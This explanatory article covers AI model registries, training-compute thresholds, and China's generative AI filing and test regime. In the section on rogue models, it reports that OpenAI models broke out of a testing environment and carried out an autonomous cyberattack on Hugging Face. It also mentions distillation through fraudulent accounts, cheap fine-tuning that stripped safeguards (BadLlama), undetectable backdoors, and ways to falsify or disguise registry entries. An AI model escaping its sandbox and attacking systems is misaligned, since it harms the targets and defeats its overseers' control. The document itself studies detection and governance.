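# Model registries and behavioural scanning for detecting rogue or unregistered AI models

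## What registries and scans are meant to find

A model registry is an official database in which the law requires artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the companies that develop them, to be listed. Behavioural scanning means judging a model by its answers to chosen prompts, or by the traces its activity leaves on computers and networks. Both are meant to help officials find out which AI systems exist and who runs them, so that they can prevent harm or establish afterwards who was responsible. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) traces the first significant registry to a 2019 order by the mayor of New York City, which covered the algorithmic tools of the city's own agencies. China announced a national registry in 2021. More recent laws and proposals concentrate on frontier models, the most capable of their time.

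People use "rogue model" to describe several different problems, and evidence that exposes one may be useless for detecting another. Knowing what a model physically is and what it takes to make one helps to tell these problems apart.

### The model as a file

A model is a trained AI system stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the system gives good answers. After that, anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Downloading it at one gigabit a second takes about three and a half hours. Running it is harder, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI systems, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

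Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, Moonshot AI, has published the model's weights. The *Kimi K3 License* (2026) licenses the model free of charge to anyone who obtains a copy, and Moonshot has no practical way to recall the copies. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell only the model's answers, or use the model only internally. Private weights can still be stolen, although *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) counts the large size of the weight file among the defender's advantages.

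A copy of a model can be changed by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning usually changes the model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. The French developer Mistral gave its Large 4 model three weeks of extra training before publishing the weights in October 2026, and its scores in coding and cyber defence rose, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Further training can also account for most of the computing behind a model. Cursor, a company that sells AI tools to programmers, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot release. Only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, a Cursor executive said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Any register needs a rule for deciding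 whether Composer 2 is a version of Kimi or a separate model, because nothing in the model's file determines this.

Distillation transfers a model's abilities without access to the original file. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, also accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. By June 2026 it had told US senators that the Chinese company Alibaba had run a larger campaign, with nearly 29 million exchanges, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign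 against Claude* (2026).

Anthropic is an interested party, but three American security agencies have since made similar accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation that names six Chinese firms and lists Claude Fable 5 as a source of training data for Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, some of Kimi K3's abilities come from Claude, but a search for stolen files would miss the connection because Kimi K3's weights are not a copy of Claude's.

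### Training compute and a worked example

A law that applies only to powerful models needs a measure of power that officials can apply before a model is in use. Most legislators have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose "systemic risk".

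Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give two ways of working out the figure. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, has a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations a second at the usual numerical precision. In practice, chips reach 20% to 60% of their peak because they are often idle while they wait for data or for other chips. At 40%, each H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 10,000 of them do 4 × 10^18. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take them 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take about 29 days.

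Erben and colleagues say a leading training run usually takes two to four months. At the same assumed speed, a developer needs roughly 24,000 to 48,000 chips to reach 10^26 operations in that time.

The other method doesn't require any knowledge of the hardware. For each word fragment (token) in the training data, training takes about six operations per active parameter: two to produce a prediction and four to correct the weights. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The difference of about 6% hardly matters for a legal threshold.

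It is unclear how well training compute indicates danger. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on AI development, calls it a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with scores on standard tests. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the proxy is becoming less reliable. Its main example is o1, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2024. The model's gains came largely from a training method that taught it to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

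They also list computing that lawmakers would have to decide whether to count: work repeated after a crash, experiments with a technique that failed, and another model's generation of training data. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computing used to generate data, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model produced a given text, but the preamble to the AI Act suggests including it.

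Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover large developers as companies, with less emphasis on individual models. Erben and colleagues concede that the correlation has weakened but still regard compute as the best measure available before release, at least for identifying the ten or twenty most advanced models. Compute is also useful for detection, regardless of how well it predicts danger, because a run of 10^26 operations requires a very large number of chips, which take up space and draw electricity.

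### Four situations behind one phrase

An unregistered model is missing from a register that a rule requires it to be on. A rogue model acts outside the control of whoever is responsible for it. A model can be either one without being the other. In practice, people use the term "rogue model" for four situations.

**A known developer has not filed.** The developer openly sells the model, but the registry has no entry for it or a false one. The natural evidence is paperwork, such as technical reports, energy disclosures and invoices from cloud computing companies. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator ask for two calculations of the model's compute and compare them. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so only a gap of ten times or more points to a breach. A developer who invents consistent figures would still pass this check.

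Outsiders can roughly estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI has done this for models whose developers disclosed too little, and by mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, with 22 more that it could not rule out. On models of known compute, the method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold of 10^25. Estimates this imprecise justify little more than a letter to the developer.

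**A training run is hidden.** During training there may be no product or public answers to examine, so the evidence has to come from people or from the chips and power that training uses. Erben and colleagues propose that cloud companies identify their largest customers and that chip sellers disclose large transactions. Satellite images and energy tracking could reveal an unreported data centre, and employees could come forward if the law protected them. The search is easier because few organisations have enough chips, but about 75% of data centres lie outside Europe, and a European regulator would need foreign help to inspect them.

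**A model was trained openly but runs where nobody has declared it.** Tracking chips and electricity does little to find such a model. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3, several hundred times fewer than a 10^26-operation training run would need, and smaller models need far fewer. An internet scan can still look for a server that responds to requests as AI software does, and the model's answers may then indicate which model it is.

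Cursor's Composer 2 illustrates the problem of identity, though Cursor had a commercial licence and breached no registration duty. Cursor did not disclose the model's origin at launch, and outsiders identified it before Cursor did. eWeek reports that users spotted references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees who had examined the model.

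**A model acts outside its owner's control.** On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). The models had broken out of a testing environment, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), whose headline uses "rogue" in the strict sense. The evidence of the attack was in traces on Hugging Face's computers, and public confirmation of whose models were responsible came from OpenAI. A registry might not have helped even with perfect compliance. McKernon and colleagues, for instance, would require registration before public deployment, and a model in internal testing has not reached that stage.

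The situations can overlap. A model that escaped and copied itself to a rented server would be both out of control and running undeclared. If a thief stole the weights and ran them on his own machines, the model might do what the thief wanted, and only its owner would have lost control of it.

### Why a list detects nothing by itself

Registers rely on developers to submit entries, so an investigator can't tell from the register alone whether a developer has failed to report a model or has none to report. Detection has to start with other evidence, such as a server that answers prompts, an unexplained power bill, an intrusion or a tip from an employee. The investigator can then check the register for the model or data centre. If it is listed, the entry gives a name and an address. If it is missing and a rule required it to be registered, its absence is evidence of a breach.

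The check works only if the registry entry records something the investigator can observe. Someone who finds a file of weights can count the parameters and query the model, but cannot read the training compute off the file, because the weights do not record how many operations training took. An entry with only the developer's name and a compute figure would satisfy a threshold law but be nearly useless for recognising a copy.

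McKernon and colleagues accept that a registry may be neither accurate nor useful unless developers face consequences for failing to register, since they have reasons to avoid the paperwork and the regulation that may follow. They propose fines, and a requirement that businesses using frontier models verify that those models are registered. That requirement would make customers help enforce registration, but it would do little about a model whose users don't intend to obey the law.

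Chemical regulation offers a working precedent for model registries, although models are easier to copy and alter than chemicals. The European Union's REACH regulation requires companies to register every substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, with its identity, uses and toxicological data. Chemicals are convenient to regulate because each further tonne requires more raw material and another delivery, and the substance does not change in transit. A second copy of Kimi K3 requires only 1.56 terabytes of disk space and a few hours, and its new holder can fine-tune it before anyone else sees it. One entry in a model register may therefore stand for a single running copy or for ten thousand, some of them altered, and regulators have no physical quantity to measure. The comparison holds better for training frontier models, because developers need tens of thousands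 of chips, which are the equivalent of raw material.

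## A proposed national registry and what each entry would record

McKernon and colleagues, including the legal scholar Hadfield, published the most detailed design for a national model registry in September 2024. Hadfield had proposed the idea a year earlier with Cuéllar and O'Reilly in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). They complained that officials knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They wanted governments to register models slightly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4 and to make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered one.

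Under the 2024 design, a developer would have to file an entry with a government agency before giving the public access to a qualifying model. The developer would send the agency a description of the model, but not its weights or training data.

### A sample entry

Suppose a company called Quillmere AI is about to release a model called Heron 2 (both invented). The entry might read as follows.

| Field | Entry for Heron 2 |
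|---|---|
| Developer | Quillmere AI Inc.; company number, address, emergency telephone number |
| Family, version, status | Heron family; Heron 2; on the market from 1 March |
| Open-source status | Closed; customers cannot obtain the weights, data or code |
| Parameters | 2 trillion in total, 300 billion active on average |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^26 operations, including 1.2 × 10^25 after the initial training |
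| Training data | 60 trillion tokens; text, labelled images of people, recorded voices |
| Architecture | Mixture-of-experts transformer with 96 layers; accepts text, images and audio, produces text |
| Hardware | Peak capacity of 5 × 10^19 operations a second, rented from one named cloud company |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, training data and source code |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of in-house tests in coding, biology and cyberattack |
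| Functions | Answers questions and writes code; also good at finding software flaws |
| Monitoring after release | Safety indicators, the level that triggers a response, and whom the company will notify |

"Mixture-of-experts" means that only part of the network works on each token, so Heron 2 has far fewer active parameters than total ones.

The developer's details are the easiest to check, using the existing company register, and they may be the most useful after an incident because officials would know whom to contact and whom to sue. Open-source status is nearly as easy to check, since anyone can look for the weights online. It matters because officials can order Quillmere to switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. The functions field needs only a few sentences in plain language, and anyone with access to the model can test whether they are accurate.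 McKernon and colleagues do not ask developers to list every use of a general-purpose model, which would be impossible.

Under the proposal, each entry would describe the model's architecture in enough detail for an expert to tell it from similar models, but not enough for a competitor to copy it. An investigator who found a file of weights on a seized server could count its parameters and layers and look for entries with the same numbers. This would narrow the search to a few models but would not distinguish the original from a fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning normally leaves both counts unchanged. Outsiders also cannot make these counts for a closed model whose weights have never leaked.

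### Checking size, compute and data

Parameters, tokens and compute can be checked against one another. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Heron 2's initial training took about 6 × 300 billion × 60 trillion, or 1.08 × 10^26, operations. Adding the later training gives the 1.2 × 10^26 in the entry.

A carefully falsified entry would still pass. If Quillmere reported 45 trillion tokens instead of 60 trillion, the formula would give 8.1 × 10^25 operations for the initial training and 9.3 × 10^25 in total. The figures would still agree, and the model's compute would appear to be below a threshold of 10^26 operations.

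McKernon and colleagues would require token counts accurate to within 5%, and total parameters and compute to within 10%. The European Commission accepts a 30% error in compute estimates under the AI Act, according to the news site PPC Land. Honest estimates vary so widely that only an auditor with the developer's training logs could enforce a 10% limit. Their 2024 proposal mentions that a registry might make audits possible later.

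A second way to estimate training compute is from the hardware, but a regulator would need the length of the training run, which the proposed entry does not include. Quillmere's rented cluster, for example, would need about 69 days at 40% of its peak speed to perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The European Union's *Model Documentation Form* does include the length of the run, in calendar days and in chip-days, together with the energy used. The form is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign the code fill in the form and show the relevant parts to the EU's AI Office on request.

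The cloud provider's name may be more useful than the capacity figure, because a regulator could check what the developer reports against the provider's invoices. McKernon and colleagues also recommend, less strongly, recording the number and type of chips. They leave out data centre locations, which could help saboteurs and spies.

Their summary lists the "amount, type, and provenance" of training data, but the detailed recommendations drop provenance. Developers would tick categories such as text, labelled images of people or genetic data, and would not have to disclose sources or copyright status. The omission is tactical. Developers treat their data as a competitive advantage and fear lawsuits, so requiring them to disclose sources could delay the whole registry. Officials would learn that Heron 2 was trained on recorded voices, but not whose voices they were or whether Quillmere had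 distilled another company's model. The European form is better here because it covers the models that a developer used to generate synthetic data.

### Fields that officials would have to take on trust

A description of security measures records what a laboratory says it does to prevent theft. To verify it, the agency would have to hire specialists to inspect the laboratory. After a theft, however, investigators could compare the description with what they found.

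Evaluations are harder to interpret. McKernon and colleagues would not prescribe any test, because in 2024 they considered the science too immature. Developers would report the tests they had chosen to run, so two entries might not be comparable, and a developer that searched less thoroughly for dangerous abilities might report fewer of them. Officials could repeat some tests after release if they had access to the model. The monitoring field would be harder to check because it concerns the company's own procedures. It would be most useful after an incident, when an investigator could ask why Quillmere had not sent the warning it had promised.

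### Which models qualify

A model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 active parameters;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a high-risk field or if someone has demonstrated that it lowers the barrier to entry in one. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattack, and a model's ability to copy and improve itself.

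Heron 2 qualifies on compute alone, as it falls short on tokens and active parameters.

McKernon and colleagues offered the numbers as an example, chosen to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. They are now out of date. The computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a threshold set just above the frontier in September 2024 would be about one-fifteenth of the frontier level in December 2026. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a fixed threshold eventually covers smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

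Developers need less compute over time to reach a given level of ability. The 2024 report cites estimates that the amount needed halves every eight or nine months. If that has continued, a developer could now match a September 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 10^25, and would not have to register on the basis of compute.

The high-risk condition also covers more models than it once did. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations, which is small by current standards. General-purpose models can now help with cyberattacks, so how many models qualify depends heavily on what a regulator accepts as a demonstration of this ability. McKernon and colleagues expected to revise the thresholds continually and hoped to replace them with tests of ability.

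### Families and updates

Developers release many versions of a model, and GPT-3 alone has had at least fifty. Under the 2024 design, related versions could share an entry as a family. A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the family's highest figure for size, compute, data or a measured dangerous ability by about 20%. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. For example, Quillmere could use another 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train a Heron 2.1, a 12.5% increase, and would only have to add the new model's name to the register.

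To discourage developers from putting all their models in one family, McKernon and colleagues would hold every member to the strictest requirements that apply to any of them. A model deployed more than two years after the first registration would have to start a new family, although another passage in their proposal gives three years as an example of when a full submission would be due. Developers would also confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

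If officials compare each version only with the one before, four successive increases of 19% would double a model's size without triggering a full submission under the 20% rule. Measuring from the last full entry would close this gap. The rule's treatment of fine-tuning, which can remove a model's safeguards with very little compute, is harder to fix. The report describes BadLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose makers did this cheaply. Such a version might need only a new name in the registry unless it scored much higher on a test of dangerous ability, and the report considered those tests unreliable in 2024.

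The design also lacks a field for a parent model, so it does not settle what happens when one company builds on another's work. The European form has one. Under the EU's guidelines, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, the second company takes on a provider's duties if its further training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. Cursor's Composer 2 would easily exceed that threshold, since most of the compute used to train it came after the Kimi base model.

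### Enforcement through customers

McKernon and colleagues prefer checks by customers to fines alone, because a government has only so many auditors. The procedure would work like this:

1. The developer files its entry, and the agency gives the model a unique identifier and a digital certificate.
2. The agency adds the model to a public search page. Anyone can look up whether a developer has registered it, but only approved officials can read the rest of the entry.
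3. A business that wants to use a model above the thresholds checks the page or asks the seller for the certificate.
4. A business that uses an unregistered model pays a fine, which for a large organisation depends on its annual turnover.
5. The agency can also fine the developer, either daily or as a percentage of turnover.

Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and American employers can face penalties for knowingly hiring people without permission to work. Requiring businesses to check that the AI models they use are registered should be effective against ordinary commercial developers, foreign or domestic, because a developer that failed to register one model could lose all its business customers in the country. Large buyers would probably ask for a contractual guarantee of registration.

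A national registry could also let officials stop the use of a model quickly. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes registration as an "off-switch" because customers would have to stop using a model if officials suspended its registration. Software might check the registration every time a customer sends a request.

If a model is missing from the search page, a customer would still have to rely on the seller to say whether it is illegal or merely below the thresholds. A certificate also shows only that somebody registered a model under a certain name. McKernon and colleagues compare it to the certificates behind the padlock in a web browser. A browser can test whether a site holds the secret key that matches its certificate, but Quillmere's customers have no comparable way to test whether their answers came from Heron 2.

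A model's name is a poor guide to what is running, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) showed with OpenAI's models in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. OpenAI attached a code to each answer that was supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt repeatedly to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. Even the most stable name, a dated version that OpenAI described as fixed, produced 37 different codes. A customer therefore could not use the codes to confirm that a model was still the one on the register. The variation does not prove that OpenAI changed the weights, because the codes also reflect hardware and software.

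### Whom the rule does not reach

Every step of this procedure depends on a transaction. A criminal who runs a downloaded open-weight model on his own machines has no supplier to question or customers to lose. The same is true of a thief with stolen weights, or a laboratory that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers. Hadfield and colleagues proposed making it illegal for individuals, too, to use an unregistered model. The 2024 report focuses on business customers, since prosecuting members of the public would waste resources.

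Hadfield leaves open whether a company should check the registration of an open-weight model it downloads for internal use. She considers this less urgent because she assumes that open-weight models are much smaller than GPT-4, which is hard to maintain after the release of Kimi K3.

Hadfield and colleagues argue that registration would still help against such people, because most companies that mean no harm would comply, and the few companies that did not register would deserve closer scrutiny. This would help officials set priorities, but only once they had noticed an unregistered model.

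Another gap is that the agency might know nothing about a model during training and internal testing. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model could cause harm in this period if developers lost control of it or someone stole the weights. They also note that American companies must register a pesticide before manufacturing it and a new drug before clinical trials. They chose a later point for AI models because early figures are unreliable and many experimental models never reach the public. After the Hugging Face attack, that choice seems too lenient.

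Reporting could also start before a model is fully trained. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers describe current and upcoming training runs to governments, including the planned data and compute. European rules may also require notification before training is complete, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Rules that apply to developers as companies could also cover their internal models.

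### Objections from developers and sceptics

Developers guard many of the numbers that the registry would collect. Stanford HAI reports that they increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, and that the most capable systems are the least transparent. McKernon and colleagues address this by proposing to keep the registry's information confidential and to leave out details such as data sources and exact layer configurations. These concessions make the proposal easier for companies to accept, but the omissions include some of the details investigators would most want.

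A confidential database would attract thieves. The report cites the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, and recommends strong security and minimal collection. Even so, the agency would hold the security measures and test results of every frontier model. The report also warns that test results could teach a malicious reader how to misuse a model. It may be safer for officials to inspect the most sensitive results at the developer's premises, though this would make models harder to compare.

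The complaint about burden is weaker, at least for large laboratories. They already have most of the information, and the registry would require two updates a year, fewer than the four that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. The burden would be more serious for the smaller firms that the registry would cover as its threshold becomes outdated.

False entries are a bigger problem. McKernon and colleagues rely on fines to deter them, citing the $2.3 billion, or 4.6% of its annual turnover, that the drug company Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses. But a large fine deters a developer only if it has a reasonable chance of being caught. Doctors could see Pfizer's promotion, whereas only people inside Quillmere could see that a token count was false, so the regulator would depend on audits or an employee willing to talk.

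Some critics fear that registration is a first step to licensing, under which a developer would need the government's permission to release a model. McKernon and colleagues reply that their registry imposes no safety standard and is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Yet they list licensing, development pauses and mandatory off-switches among the measures the registry could support. Hadfield and colleagues call registration an important foundational step towards licensing where the public sees a need. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues for the stricter system, in which developers should release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that they are safe.

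Critics are right that registration can be close to licensing. If officials can suspend a registration because they consider a model dangerous, and customers must then stop using it, the developer needs the officials' continuing permission to stay in business. A law could limit this power by specifying the grounds for suspension and giving developers a right of appeal.

### Fields that would help identify a model

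An entry such as Heron 2's would help officials find Quillmere but would do little to help them recognise the model itself. A cryptographic hash of the weights would be a useful addition. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters, and in practice two different files never produce the same one. An investigator who found a weight file could calculate its hash in minutes or hours and search the register for a match. The European form has a "model authenticity" field, where a developer gives a secure hash if it distributes the model's files, or a web address if it offers a service.

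A hash match is very strong evidence, but a failure to match means little because changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so even light fine-tuning would hide the connection. *Confidential Model Sharing Protocol for Distributed Transfer Learning and Blockchain-Governed Access* (2026) describes a record that combines an identifier derived from the model's contents with its version and parent model. That would let an investigator trace declared descendants, but anyone hiding a model's origin would not declare it.

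A hash also doesn't show whether a model is safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that even with access to the weights, there is no generally effective way to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

An investigator cannot calculate the hash of a model that runs on somebody else's server. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identity records for AI agents that contain a model hash and version number, so that a regulator who had approved version 2.1 could spot an agent running version 3.0. This works only if something ties the record to the software that is running. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a method in which a protected part of the provider's hardware records the weights and settings when the model starts, then signs each answer with a key linked to that record. This method requires the provider's cooperation, so it suits registered companies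 but does not work against a rogue server.

Each entry would include the model's replies to a set of prompts that officials gave it at registration. If officials later found an unidentified service, they could send it the same prompts and compare the replies without the operator's cooperation. *DistDNA* (2026) suggests enrolling models in this way for inventories and investigations of origin. Officials should choose the prompts and keep them secret, because a developer who knew them could train a modified model to give the original replies.

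*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses another possible field, a watermark that the developer builds into the weights. Making one that survives common modifications without side effects remains an open problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions a much simpler method, which is to train a model to give its name and version when asked. This would help identify models whose operators are honest, but anyone who wanted to disguise a model could instruct or train it to answer differently.

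Officials would have stored answers only for registered models, but they would also be searching for unregistered ones. *DistDNA* warns that false attribution is especially harmful when the right model is absent from the collection. A matching program that always picked the closest entry might name Heron 2 as the source of answers from a model that was never registered. The program would need to be able to report no match, and investigators would need other evidence, such as documents or the weights themselves, before they accused Quillmere.

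## China's register and its search for unregistered services

China runs the largest AI model register in operation. By 31 October 2026 it listed 1,245 generative AI services and 955 applications that draw on them, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A service needs an entry if it is open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion or help people to organise. McKernon and colleagues would instead select models mainly by size.

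### From a notice to a test

The register began with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees. Rules in force since March 2022 gave companies ten working days after launch to report their name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, so officials learned of a service only once it was running. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, voices and video) extended the duty to companies that supply the technology to others. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its own app and website and once for the products it sells to businesses.

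The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, repeat the filing duty in nearly the same words, but officials began to apply it differently. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the change in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Officials kept the old algorithm filing, largely as a formality, and added a much harder procedure for generative AI open to the public, in which they tested the model before launch. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

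China now has two tracks for generative AI. A company with its own model applies through its provincial internet office for a national filing. A company whose application only calls a filed model, usually through a programming interface (API), registers with the local office. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analyses more than 6,000 register entries and counts a fine-tuned open-weight model as newly developed. On that reading, a product like Cursor's Composer 2 would need its own filing in China, even though it started from a Moonshot model.

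Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms merely register their safety assessments. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's argument, at least for public chatbots. A company cannot formally fail, because it can adjust its model and try again, but it cannot launch in the meantime. Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months.

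The register has grown quickly. The table compares the October count with earlier counts from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
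|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings rose by two-thirds in the first ten months of 2026, and registrations more than doubled. Most of the rise in registrations came after the CAC launched an enforcement campaign at the end of April. Digital Policy Alert reports that local offices registered 46 applications in January and February (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*) and 49 in March and April. The totals imply about 200 more from May to August, and another 224 followed in September and October. The campaign may have pushed companies to register, though more companies may simply have been launching AI products.

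Qian found that dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its top reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. These subsidies are one way to address McKernon and colleagues' worry that developers would avoid a register. They also make the number of filings a poor measure of how many capable models China has, since some companies may file mainly for the reward.

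### What an applicant submits

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the procedure. The company gets a form from the provincial office, assesses its own model and describes the service's functions, algorithm, training data and content moderation. It attaches a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

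Provincial officials review the papers and test the model. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the CAC, which does its own review and technical evaluation. The CAC gives each successful service a filing number and publishes the number. If the CAC rejects the application, the company has to start again. The lighter track requires most of the same papers but no safety assessment report, and services on it receive a "launch number" instead of a filing number.

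The company must also provide two kinds of test account, one with its added moderation and one without. Many chatbots have separate filters that block a bad answer after the model has written it. With both accounts, officials can see whether the model avoids prohibited content by itself or relies on the filter. The difference matters if the weights leave the company, because the filter is not part of them.

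The Guangzhou list does not include training compute, a hash of the weights or a stored set of the model's answers, so the papers would not help an investigator recognise a copy. Officials could use the test accounts to collect answers for later comparison, but the guide does not include this step.

### The test behind a filing number

The test follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Under the standard, developers are to write three banks of questions, update them at least monthly, and draw random samples from them.

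| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for prohibited content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

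- Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination.
- Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

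The first bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the politics and discrimination groups, and at least 20 on each of the other risks. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer chooses the subjects of the remaining 870.

A model could do well on the first two banks by refusing every sensitive question. The third bank is meant to prevent this. It covers China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model has to discuss them without making prohibited statements.

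People judge the answers to one sample of at least 1,000 questions, and software judges a sample of the same size using keywords or a classifier. A model can produce prohibited content in 100 of 1,000 answers and still pass. A model slightly below the 90% threshold can also pass by chance. If the questions are independent and its true rate of acceptable answers is 89%, it would reach 90% on a sample of 1,000 about one time in six.

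A larger weakness is that the developer writes the test questions. The standard also recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training. If a developer trained its model on questions much like those in its test, the model would get a high score, but that score would be little evidence of how it handles different questions.

Officials partly compensate by running their own tests, but they have not published the questions. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had given this work to outside agencies, and everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to focus mainly on content. None of the 31 risks is an ability to break into computers or to help someone make a biological weapon, so a model could give polite, lawful answers to all 2,000 questions and still be able to do either. Testers have to measure those abilities in other ways.

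The standard requires developers to look regularly for backdoors, but an assessor only has to check that the developer has a method and has kept records of using it. After a major update, the developer repeats its own safety assessment, and the assessor likewise looks for the record. In its introduction, CSET doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry and how quickly companies release models.

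### How officials look for services that have not filed

Most of the search takes place where the public finds AI products. The Cyberspace Administration of China tells companies to display the name of the model they use and its filing or launch number, prominently in the application or on its product page. Without examining the model, anyone can compare the number with the public list or notice that it is missing. A missing number gives officials a reason to investigate.

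The number does not prove that a product runs the registered model, however. A dishonest company could copy another product's number, or register one model and run a different one. The same weakness affects McKernon and colleagues' proposal that business customers check a model's registration.

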